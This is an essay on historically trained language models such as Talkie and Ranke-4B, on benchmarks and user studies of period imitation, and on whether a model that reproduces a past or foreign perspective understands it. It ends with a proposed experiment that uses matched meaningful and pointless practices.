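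Ranke-4B is a family of models with four billion parameters each and cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. Its makers at the University of Zurich named it after Leopold von Ranke, the German historian who wanted to show the past "how it actually was". Göttlich and colleagues write that they trained and fine-tuned each model only on texts from before its cut-off date. This rule is stricter than the one Talkie's makers followed, but a conversational model still needs example questions to train on, and there are no genuine conversations between people of 1913 and people of today. The range of cut-off dates lets a historian compare the answers of a model that ends in 1933 with those of one that ends in 1939.

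However, a cut-off date doesn't place a model in a particular year. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, reports in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that he asked it a hundred times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. Talkie sometimes named Herbert Hoover as the American president, and once named James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. Breen also found that the etiquette manuals had made Talkie's conversation more late Victorian, although the underlying model contains plenty about the 1920s. Herder thought that each people and age had to be understood from its own centre, but Talkie mixes a century or more of writers who would have disagreed about a great deal.

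### The Chronologic benchmark

Chronologic, which Underwood's group published in September 2026, tests whether a model can write from a more specific position. Its 866 questions come from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, and most include a description of the writer whose answer the model should give. For one question, the model must say how central Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's minute on education. An answer that credits Macaulay is therefore wrong here, although a British commission gave much the same answer in 1882.

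The researchers scored written answers by having Claude models compare them, in pairs, with the genuine text and with several wrong answers. For questions that leave room for interpretation, they set the scale so that another genuine passage would average 90. Six human readers checked the ranking on 90 pairs of answers and agreed with the automated scores 69 per cent of the time and with one another 67 per cent, so the scores are about as reliable as a human reader's opinion. In the table, which gives some of the results, the column for passages covers prose, verse and dialogue written for a specified context, and the last column shows how many years too modern the style was.

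| Model | Method | Passages | Knowledge | Years too modern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | prompt | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | prompt | 44.0 | 68.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | fine-tuning | 53.8 | 62.7 | 2.9 |
| Talkie, chat version | only texts before 1931 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | prompt | 71.7 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | prompt | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

These results go against the tentative conclusion of 2025. Prompting, which had been the worst method, now works best with the strongest models, and Talkie did worse than any recent commercial model even on facts that people of the period knew. The strongest models also used the description of the writer. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions, its score for passages fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

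Talkie did better when the researchers calculated how probable each open model made the genuine answer compared with the wrong ones, without having the model write anything. The original Talkie, before it was trained for conversation, came first in every category, though it picked the genuine passage only 25 per cent of the time. A modern model may give an authentic sentence a low probability because people no longer write that way. Underwood and colleagues think that a better historical model could show how usual a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book was in different decades or countries. A modern model isn't suited to that, even if it can produce one good imitation.

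Even the best imitations are still recognisable as imitations. Models caricature past periods as they do countries. In model-written Victorian dialogue, characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women are exaggeratedly pious.

A subtler fault appears in one of the wrong answers to a question about what can be affirmed of the soul's fate after death. The question comes from *The Theosophical Forum*, a religious periodical published in New York in 1903. The wrong answer begins "According to Theosophical doctrine" and describes that doctrine accurately. The genuine writer simply asserted that the personality "retreats within the body, back into the germ" from which the body grew. He was a believer writing for other believers, so he had no reason to present his conviction as the doctrine of a group. The wrong answer would suit an encyclopedia, but it plainly describes theosophy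 from outside.

Underwood's group expects models to improve further by reflecting more on their own drafts. When reasoning models compared their own poor answers with the genuine text, they chose the genuine text 71 to 84 per cent of the time. The group cites Gadamer's fusion of horizons in support. The parallel in method is fair, but a high score for period prose doesn't show that a model's outlook has widened as Gadamer thought an interpreter's does.

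### Whose voices survive

A historical language model learns only from text that was written down, printed, preserved and scanned, and chambermaids and dockers left much less of it than professional men did. In Grigorian and Yaghoobian's corpus, 37 per cent of the documents are parliamentary or legal, and masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by five to one. When Breen asked Talkie seventy times about its age, occupation and home, it nearly always described a man, very often in London, with a profession such as physician or journalist.

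Underwood's group tried to correct for this when choosing its texts, adding books by women, the autobiography of a man who had been enslaved, and English books printed in Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. The group still warns that published writing mostly records elite experience, and that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a very different test.

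Adding texts can't always supply a missing point of view. One question in Chronologic comes from *Kin-da-shon's Wife* (1892), a novel about Alaska by the American writer Carrie Willard. The model has to supply a line for Yealh-neddy, an arrogant Alaskan character, and the right answer is the line Willard gave him. That is reasonable in a test of how people wrote in 1892, but a model that answers correctly has reproduced an American's idea of an Alaskan. A reader who wants to know what such a man lived for learns instead how Willard imagined him. The same problem can arise wherever a corpus contains more writing by administrators and missionaries than by the people they described.

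Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue that developers should not remove the prejudices in the historical record. In their model, "progress" lies close to "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it lies close to "improvement" and "invention". They think a historian of empire needs to see these associations, and they are right, because a model that gave Victorian imperialists modern opinions would hide what the historian is studying.

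They are less convincing when they treat their model's mistakes as evidence about Victorian thought. Given the word "computer", the model produced text about an enlarged lung full of pus, which they explain as a chain of association from calculation to disease statistics to lungs. But the Victorians already used "computer" for a person who did calculations, so a better model of their language would have produced text about a clerk. They may have read the chain into the output, much as Herder took the Ossian poems, largely Macpherson's own work, for the voice of an ancient people.

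Breen suggests tuning models on other kinds of records, such as the trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and thieves gave evidence. This would add a wider range of voices, but clerks and printers decided what to keep, and people on trial for their lives had reasons not to say what they valued.

### Reading Scott and talking to Talkie

A model could help people understand the past without understanding anything itself, as a printed novel does. Berlin admired Walter Scott's historical novels for this. In *The Roots of Romanticism*, his 1965 Washington lectures, he argued that Scott portrayed past ages so attractively that readers had to take the values of those ages seriously alongside their own, and could no longer assume that the present was simply an improvement.

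In *Waverley* (1814), Scott's novel about the Jacobite rising of 1745, an English court is about to condemn a Highland chief when his clansman Evan Dhu offers to fetch six men, himself included, to die in the chief's place. People in the courtroom laugh, and Evan answers that they may be right to laugh if they think six poor men's lives are not worth the chief's. But if they laugh because they think he wouldn't come back, they know nothing of a Highlander's heart or a gentleman's honour. After this speech, most readers can see how a man could live and die for a chief, even though few want one themselves.

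Scott achieved this while allowing anachronism. In the preface to *Ivanhoe* (1819) he argued that a novelist has to translate his subject into the manners and language of his own age, and his twelfth-century knights would fail a benchmark for twelfth-century speech. The speech that helps a reader see the point of a value may therefore differ from a perfect imitation. Scott also knew a great deal about the Highlands, and as a boy he had heard stories from men who had fought in the rising, so he could choose a speech that explained Evan's loyalty. Talkie produces probable sentences whether or not they explain anything, though it has the advantage that a reader can ask it questions.

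Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tested whether talking to Talkie would weaken the common belief that people used to be morally better. They randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk to either Talkie (121 people) or GPT-5.5, a modern model (119 people). Before and after the conversation, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

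Participants first learned which kind of model they had and chatted with it briefly. They then had to predict its verdict on four practices and its reason for each, with up to three attempts and feedback. The practices came from a set of twelve that included spanking children, contraception, paid work for married women and marriage between people of different races. Participants then had a second free conversation with the model. Most people took about 22 minutes to finish the study.

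Participants who talked to Talkie lowered their rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while those who talked to GPT-5.5 lowered it from 5.54 to 5.39. Neither group changed its rating of people today. The gap between past and present shrank by 0.79 points more with Talkie (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15), and the belief in moral decline disappeared. Talkie's users were also more likely to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not reliably more likely to say it had made them reconsider their own values.

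Yakura and colleagues are cautious about what caused this, because the two models differed in size, style and ability as well as date, and participants knew that Talkie was historical. They recommend a follow-up with an existing modern model of the same design. They measured the effect within minutes, so it may not last. They describe the Talkie in the experiment as instruction-tuned in one place and as not instruction-tuned in another, so it is unclear whether the training with Claude could have influenced the answers.

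A larger problem is that the result may not reflect better understanding. The researchers had no survey from 1930 of how much people valued kindness, so they can't show that the lower rating is more accurate. All twelve practices were contested, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of them. Participants mostly questioned Talkie about women, race and homosexuality, where they already expected to disagree with it. Many may have concluded that people who held such views cared less about being kind. But Talkie called spanking justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse", a reason that concerns the child's good. A parent in 1930 could have valued kindness as much as any participant and disagreed about what it required.

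Predicting Talkie's reasons was the part of the experiment closest to what Berlin wanted. Participants did it well, with their best attempts averaging 4.27 out of 5, where 5 meant the right verdict for substantially the right reason. But those who predicted better did not change their view of the past more than others did, or report more insight. Exposure to Talkie's opinions seems to have mattered more than understanding the reasons for them. One participant wrote, "It showed me morality is relative to the time you live in", which is closer to the relativism Berlin rejected than to seeing what somebody in 1930 lived for.

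Nobody in the study read a novel or old letters instead, so it doesn't show whether Talkie does better or worse than Scott. A stricter comparison would give each person Talkie, a novel or a set of letters, then ask them to explain the choices of a real diarist of 1930 whom none of them had read. For now, Breen advises using these models as a way into the sources and never as a replacement for them.

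## Does reproducing a perspective amount to understanding it?

Talkie approved of spanking on the ground that it keeps a child from doing worse, a reason a parent in 1930 could have given. Whether Talkie understood that reason depends on what "understood" means, and people who disagree about whether machines understand are often answering different questions. Suppose a model writes a letter in which a Carthusian monk explains why he gave up conversation. A reader might ask whether the letter is accurate enough that Carthusians would recognise themselves in it. He might also ask whether the process behind it resembles interpretation, connecting the silence with the monks' prayers, rule and hopes, or whether the model feels any of the attraction of silence. Or he might ask Berlin's question, whether the letter is evidence that silence is an end a human being could live by.

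Accurate reproduction, good interpretation and feeling do not always occur together. A photocopy of a real monk's letter is perfectly accurate, and it is good evidence that silence is a human value, but the photocopier doesn't understand or feel anything. A historian of monasteries may interpret the same letter very well without wanting to be silent for an hour. Herder felt a great deal when he read Ossian but was wrong about what he was reading. Comparisons with surveys and period texts test only accuracy. The philosophical arguments about machines mostly concern how they produce a reproduction and whether they feel anything.

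### Rooms, octopuses and lions

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) set out the main arguments that a language model does not understand what it writes. The best known is the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce fluent answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that handling symbols by rule is not enough for meaning. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole room might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and would still know no Chinese.

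In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary goes from symbols to more symbols and never reaches what the symbols are about. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this to language models with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps it, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it can't give useful help because it has never had access to the world the words describe.

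The octopus could learn only from the messages of two islanders, whereas a model has processed a lot of writing about bears and can give sensible advice about them. This answers the example but does not refute the argument, since Bender and Koller held that no amount of text would supply the missing connection. Some of Vico's evidence shows what might be missing. In *Geisteswissenschaft and the Natural Sciences*, a 1973 Princeton lecture, Berlin lists words that Vico thought early peoples had taken from their own bodies, such as the mouths of rivers, the necks of land and the veins of metal. On Vico's account, someone who said that the blood boiled in his heart was describing anger much as he felt it. A model can learn from how people use these words that rivers have mouths and that angry blood boils. But it has no body, so it can't check the metaphor against its own anger, as a reader can.

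In the same lecture, Berlin says that people have an "inside view" of one another that they can't have of a tree, because they know what it is to have a motive, to plan and to strive for something. If having motives of one's own is the only way to understand other people's, a model that has none can't understand anyone, however much text it was trained on.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) also suggests that reproducing a perspective does not amount to understanding it. He wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes a traveller in a strange country who has mastered the language but still does not understand the people. Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, such as greeting, promising and mourning, and that people understand one another because they share many of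 these activities. He called the whole a form of life. A language model resembles the traveller more than the lion, because it has the language but has never taken part in greeting or mourning.

The remark is about whether we could understand the lion, whereas the question here is whether a model understands us. The lion's words would be hard to follow because they would belong to a lion's life. A model has no such life. Its words come from ours, and people usually follow its sentences without trouble. So the lion gives no reason to doubt that a human reader could learn something true from a model's account of the monk. But Wittgenstein's remark about the traveller is a reason to doubt that fluency in the monk's language amounts to understanding him.

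Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also starts from Wittgenstein, but argues that models lack the standing to make commitments, which neither a body nor experience of the world would give them. He takes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that asserting something is a commitment to give reasons for it when asked, or back down. When a person talks to a model, only the person can do this. The person decides whether the answer is correct and is responsible for what happens if they use it, and the answer counts for something only if they act on it. Fenoglio thinks greater ability would not change this, because ability does not confer standing, just as knowing the law does not make someone a judge. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a standing, and he treats the question of whether they understand as secondary.

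This account explains well why nobody should treat a model as a witness. An anthropologist who publishes a false description of the Crow may have to withdraw it, and her reputation suffers if she made it up. The account explains understanding less well. A three-year-old understands much of what her parents tell her before anyone holds her to her word, and an anonymous author who never answers for his book may have understood his subject perfectly.

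### What a system can learn from text

Those who think that models understand something usually define understanding by what it enables one to do. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information reliably across many tasks, from human-like understanding, and competence at a task from agency. A model may have considerable functional understanding, but Lin warns against treating its fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. On this view, the claim that a model understands monastic silence is a claim about what it can do. It might predict which interruptions would trouble a Carthusian, distinguish his reasons for silence from a Trappist's, and notice when a novel gets those reasons wrong.

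Van Duijn and colleagues report three replies to Searle and his successors. The first is that many concepts get their meaning mainly from their relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and text contains the kind of relations that give such words their meaning. The second is that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered because they belong to a community that has used the words. People talk about the Andromeda galaxy this way, and a model trained on a community's writing might be able to do the same. The third is that researchers should look inside the models to find out whether they contain the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide.

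One group found that the relations among colour words in models trained only on text match the relations among colours in human vision. This fits the imitation games in which colour-blind players talked about red and green as well as anyone. Talk about an experience evidently carries much of its structure. Many of the values that Berlin cared about, such as honour, liberty and holiness, are closer to justice than to red, so the objection from grounding may be weaker against his test than against an account of taste or pain. It still has some force, because honour matters to people for how it feels to have it or lose it, and not as an abstract relation.

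Other findings show that what models learn from text can be shallow. GPT-4, released in 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Models that reason at length do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer text is. In 2025 Mancoridis and colleagues described "Potemkin understanding", in which a model defines a rhyme scheme correctly but then fails to use it, in ways that no person who could define it would. A model could likewise define the Crow coup correctly and then award one to a warrior whom no enemy had seen. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that the understanding that models show in use is real but uneven, and the evidence supports this better than either extreme view.

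### Whether the process resembles interpretation

An interpreter has to distinguish what is true from what the people he studies believe. Otherwise he could not understand why someone would kill a captive to save the harvest. Psychologists test this ability with stories about false beliefs, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann 2026) reviews how language models do on them. In one story, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, often answered correctly that she would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model often still gave the same answer. Pi and colleagues later showed that many of these mistakes disappear if the story includes the fact that people can see through a transparent bag. The model could represent a belief, but it failed to work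 out what a person in that position would see.

Right answers don't show how a model reached them, so experiments that examine its internal activity are more useful here. Van Duijn and colleagues describe one on two small models. The researchers could read off, from a model's internal activity, both what a character in a story believed and what was actually true. When they altered the activity representing the character's belief, the model's answers changed, so the model was using this information. A follow-up by another group found that the representation of the facts was fairly stable, while that of the character's belief shifted with irrelevant changes in wording. This is a rudimentary version of what Berlin asks of an outsider. Researchers have shown it only for short stories about where somebody thinks an object is, which is much simpler than seeing why anyone would die for a boundary.

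Psychologists also disagree about how people understand one another. Some think we apply a rough theory of how minds work, some think we use our own minds to imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and others think we do both. Berlin's inside view puts him with those who stress imagination. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that such simulation seems to need a mental and emotional life of one's own, whereas a language model could have learned a theory of minds from the fairy tales and novels in its training text. If people rely partly on such a theory too, then a language model does part of what a human interpreter does, but without the simulation.

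Geertz's account of interpretation seems to favour the models, because it does not require an interpreter to share anyone's feelings. A model has processed a vast number of the public signs that he thought anthropologists read, including much of the myth and law that survives in print. But Geertz could watch and question the young widower he knew in Java, and the widower's neighbours could tell him when he had misunderstood, whereas a model depends on what people chose to write down.

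Two experiments with much simpler material suggest that gaps in its training data can keep a model from learning a consistent picture of its subject. Researchers trained a model on taxi rides in Manhattan until it predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When they introduced valid but unusual detours, its performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from its predictions was full of impossible streets. In the same study, a model trained on random games of Othello learned a consistent picture of the board, but one trained on championship games did not. Championship games leave out most possible positions, as taxi rides leave out most possible routes. Writers also leave gaps, because they don't explain what all their readers know. A Crow grandmother had no reason to explain in writing what a coup was for, and Linderman learned about the coup-stick because he was a stranger who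 asked. So the concepts people use most effortlessly may be the ones their texts explain least, and those are the concepts Geertz thought an anthropologist had to grasp.

If a model interpreted cultures as a whole, its answers should also be consistent across tasks. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave American and Chinese systems eight tasks on which East Asians and North Americans tend to differ, running each task 100 times for every combination of system and prompt language. In one task, the systems chose which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans with the dog. Neither the developer's country nor the prompt's language consistently produced the human pattern. Chinese prompts led to landscapes with more objects, as in drawings by East Asian participants,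 but to scene descriptions that mentioned fewer objects, where Japanese participants mention more. Part of the inconsistency may come from the design, since separate image generators drew the landscapes, and the language of a prompt is a weak hint about whom to portray. Still, people who grew up in one culture show these habits together without instruction, while the systems showed some of them on some tasks, which looks more like a collection of learned associations than a point of view.

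Vico's principle that makers understand what they have made suggests that people can understand a model's output, because the model learned from texts that people wrote. It gives less support to the claim that the model understands people. No living reader made the psalms or the Sun Dance any more than the model did, but Vico thought readers could understand such things because they have the same kind of mind as the makers. A defender of the models would have to argue that training on human expression gives them something like that mind, and the result about colour words is modest evidence for this.

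The models themselves are a difficult case for Vico. Engineers built them and know every arithmetical step from input to output. But Keller and Eisenmann explain that nobody can predict from these steps what a model will be able to do, and that researchers investigate trained models with probes and interventions, much as a biologist investigates an animal. Vico could answer that engineers made only the training procedure, which then set billions of numbers that no person chose. Even so, people can make something and still have to study it from outside.

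### Empathy scores

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person thinks and feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. This roughly matches the two senses of "understanding" in Berlin. An outsider can see why the monk values silence, and he may also feel somewhat drawn to it himself. The match is only rough because someone can feel drawn to silence without sharing any particular monk's emotion.

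Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave eleven models standard psychological tests of both kinds. On a test of which emotion a situation is likely to produce, GPT-4o scored 0.80 and psychology students at the University of Sydney scored 0.71. Three models got perfect scores on a set of stories about misunderstandings, bluffs, white lies and persuasion. The people they outscored were children, the best of them British eight-year-olds, so the result is little evidence of how the models compare with adults. When shown photographs of eyes, GPT-4o did about as well as Italian master's students, while Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness 6 per cent of the time.

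The results reversed on affective empathy, which Williams and Rosman measured with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire. In it, people say how often they have certain feelings, for example when they see someone treated badly. Undergraduates scored about 45 out of 64. GPT-4o scored highest of the eleven models, at 14, and five models scored 0. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have little affective empathy, and suggest that this could make their emotional support more consistent.

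The questionnaire probably doesn't measure that. Half of its statements describe a lack of feeling and are scored in reverse, so somebody who answered "never" to everything would score 32. A model could score 0 by giving the most callous answer to every statement, but it seems likelier that the researchers counted refusals and unusable answers as zero. Developers commonly train chatbots to deny having feelings, and different training would produce a different score. Van Duijn and colleagues consider such self-reports weak evidence about consciousness, for which there is no agreed measure. Fenoglio describes experiments in which researchers planted the representation of a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. It sometimes did, but not reliably. A model's reports about itself may therefore occasionally reflect its internal state, but they don't prove that it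 has feelings.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, tested nine newer models on 480 items in English and Chinese. On some items the model had to name an emotion or judge how serious a crisis was. On others it replied to somebody in distress, and judges compared pairs of replies. Doing well on one kind of task did not mean doing well on the other. GPT-5 was second of the nine at the recognition tasks in Chinese and last in Chinese dialogue. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was much worse at recognition but came second in Chinese dialogue and first in English. In one scenario, a woman prepares a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary, and her husband comes home late without a present, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, another Chinese model, identified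 her unspoken hurt that he could remember somebody else's occasion and forget hers. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered several options.

All the models were weakest at recognising hidden emotions, and none scored above 38 per cent on these items in English. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a younger colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models read the question as a sign of hurt, but the experts who wrote the item read it as restrained hostility. An outsider studying another people constantly faces this difficulty, as with the Javanese widower's fixed smile, because much of what people value shows in what they decline to say.

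A reply that judges prefer may also sound understanding without being so. Eyal and colleagues found that couples judged each other no more accurately when they felt sure of their judgments, and there is no reason to expect that the feeling of being understood by a chatbot is any more reliable. Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences rewards empathetic phrases, and they call the result "stochastic empathy".

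These studies show that models are often good at saying what a person probably feels, but they leave open whether a model feels anything. That question matters less for Berlin's purposes than it seems to, because he asked whether human beings could see a value as an end to live by. If the model feels nothing, its own reaction to the monk's silence is no evidence on this point, and if it feels something, its feelings are not obviously human. What it writes can be useful only because of some connection with the people it writes about.

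### Why the test must be able to fail

No author discussed here makes the next argument, which applies a familiar principle about evidence to Berlin's test. An observation supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. For example, a positive pregnancy test is not evidence of pregnancy if the test gives a positive result for everyone.

A current model will readily write a first-person defence of worshipping wood because it is wood. It may describe the grain under the hand, the smell after rain, and the patience of a tree that was already two centuries old when the speaker was born. These are reasons for loving trees, but Berlin's worshippers had no reason to give except that the trees were wood. The model has replaced their practice with one that outsiders can understand, and a reader moved by the passage may believe he understands the wood-worshippers when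 he understands only the substitute.

The point can be put as a calculation. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after the defence = odds before × P(fluent defence | value is intelligible) / P(fluent defence | value is not intelligible)

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a practice makes sense and that it doesn't. If the model writes a fluent defence for 98 per cent of practices that make sense and 95 per cent of those that don't, the ratio of the two rates is 1.03, and reading the defence should raise his confidence from 50 to about 51 per cent. If the rates were 90 and 30 per cent, the ratio would be 3, and his confidence should rise to 75 per cent. I made up these numbers, but with any others the change in his confidence would still depend on the ratio and not on the quality of the prose.

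The photocopied letter is strong evidence that some monk valued silence, even though the photocopier understands nothing. If no monk had valued silence, there would have been no letter to copy. A model's letter is weaker evidence because the model could have written it whether or not any such monk existed.

A good novelist could also write a persuasive wood-worshipper, and the novelist's pages would be no better as evidence than a model's. But Berlin's test is whether people can see how someone might live by the value, not whether they can write a defence of it, and people sometimes report that they can't see it. Berlin did so about wood, and most readers balk at the claim in Walton's story that Giselda did right. A novelist who is honest with himself may also notice that he had to invent a reason to make the character work, and a model might be able to notice this too. Its willingness to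 write the defence when told to doesn't show that it can't, any more than an actor's performance shows that he believes his lines.

The test must be able to fail, but no single failure has to be conclusive. The test is informative as long as whoever applies it fails more often with practices that have no point than with practices that have one.

### An experiment with matched practices

Researchers could test whether a model meets this requirement by giving it descriptions of practices that look alike, only some of which have a point. The examples below are invented. In a real experiment, the first would describe a custom that people actually keep.

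| Version | What the people do | What they say about it |
|---|---|---|
| With its own reason | When a fisherman dies, his neighbours turn his boat over on the beach and leave it for a year. | To sail it sooner would be to take his place before his family had finished mourning. |
| With a borrowed reason | The same. | An upturned boat teaches children not to waste food. |
| With no reason | They turn over every boat that has seven planks and leave it for a year. | It has seven planks. They expect no luck from this, remember nobody by it and want nothing from it. |

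The researchers would ask the model to explain to a stranger what these people see in their practice. They would not ask whether the practice makes sense, since that would reveal that some practices don't, and they would not tell the model to speak as a believer. They would record whether the model says, without a hint, that it can't find the point, and whether it adds reasons that the description rules out. A model that claimed the owners of seven-plank boats revere the number seven would fail in the same way as the defender of wood.

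Two rates are needed to score the answers, because a model that doubted everything would also catch all the pointless practices. If H is the share of pointless practices that the model flags and F the share of genuine ones that it flags by mistake, psychologists measure the ability to tell them apart by

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. A model that flags 80 per cent of the pointless practices and 20 per cent of the real ones has a d′ of about 1.7. One that flags both at the same rate scores 0, whether the rate is high or low. People who know nothing of the cultures concerned should take the same test, since without their scores nobody could say whether 1.7 is good.

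The main risk is that the model would flag whatever sounds unfamiliar. The cipher experiment showed how much models depend on the likelihood of a text, and descriptions of pointless practices will usually be unlikely. Researchers would therefore need pointless practices that sound ordinary and real ones that sound bizarre, such as the Callatiae eating their dead parents. They could use an untuned model to check that the two sets of descriptions are about equally likely. They should also take the real practices from unpublished fieldwork, because a model that had read about a custom could repeat the explanation without working anything out. Berlin's wood example is unusable because his essays and the commentaries on them are in print.

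In the other half of the experiment, insiders who keep the real customs would read several explanations without knowing who had written them. Some would come from the model, some from members of their own community and some from outsiders who had studied the descriptions for as long as they liked. A few would include the borrowed reason, the remark about wasting food, to check that the insiders were reading carefully. The insiders would say which explanations they accept and correct the ones they reject. The researchers could then see whether a correction about mourning also improves the model's account of a related custom, such as what the family does with the dead man's nets. The couples whom Eyal and colleagues studied did not carry over what they had learned by asking, so a model that did would be doing something people often don't.

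Insiders' acceptance of an account of their customs is good evidence for it but not proof, because insiders may disagree among themselves and some will not know why they do what they do, as with the English habit of touching wood. Asking only the elders or the clergy would also be a mistake, since they may give the official reason for a custom that most people keep for a different reason.

Parts of this design already exist. Ullman's popcorn stories are matched in this way, since making the bag transparent changes one detail and removes the false belief. The EWoK test, which van Duijn and colleagues mention, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences to test basic physical and social knowledge, and models did worse on it than people. Collins and Evans's imitation games use insider judges, though these judge only whether a player can pass as a member. The new part would be asking whether a practice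 has a point and including some practices that have none.

If a model never flagged a practice as pointless, its defences of foreign values would be no evidence of whether those values are human, although they might still contain accurate facts. If it reliably flagged pointless practices and insiders accepted its explanations of the others, its verdict that a custom makes sense would carry some weight, like the opinion of a well-read outsider. The model might do all this without feeling anything. Its verdicts would also still reflect the explanations that people have written down, so they would probably be more reliable about societies with a large literature than about those described by strangers.

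For the Homeric Greeks and other peoples who no longer exist, researchers could run only the first half. They would have to judge the model by its record with living peoples, because a model that invented reasons for the owners of seven-plank boats could also invent them for Achilles.
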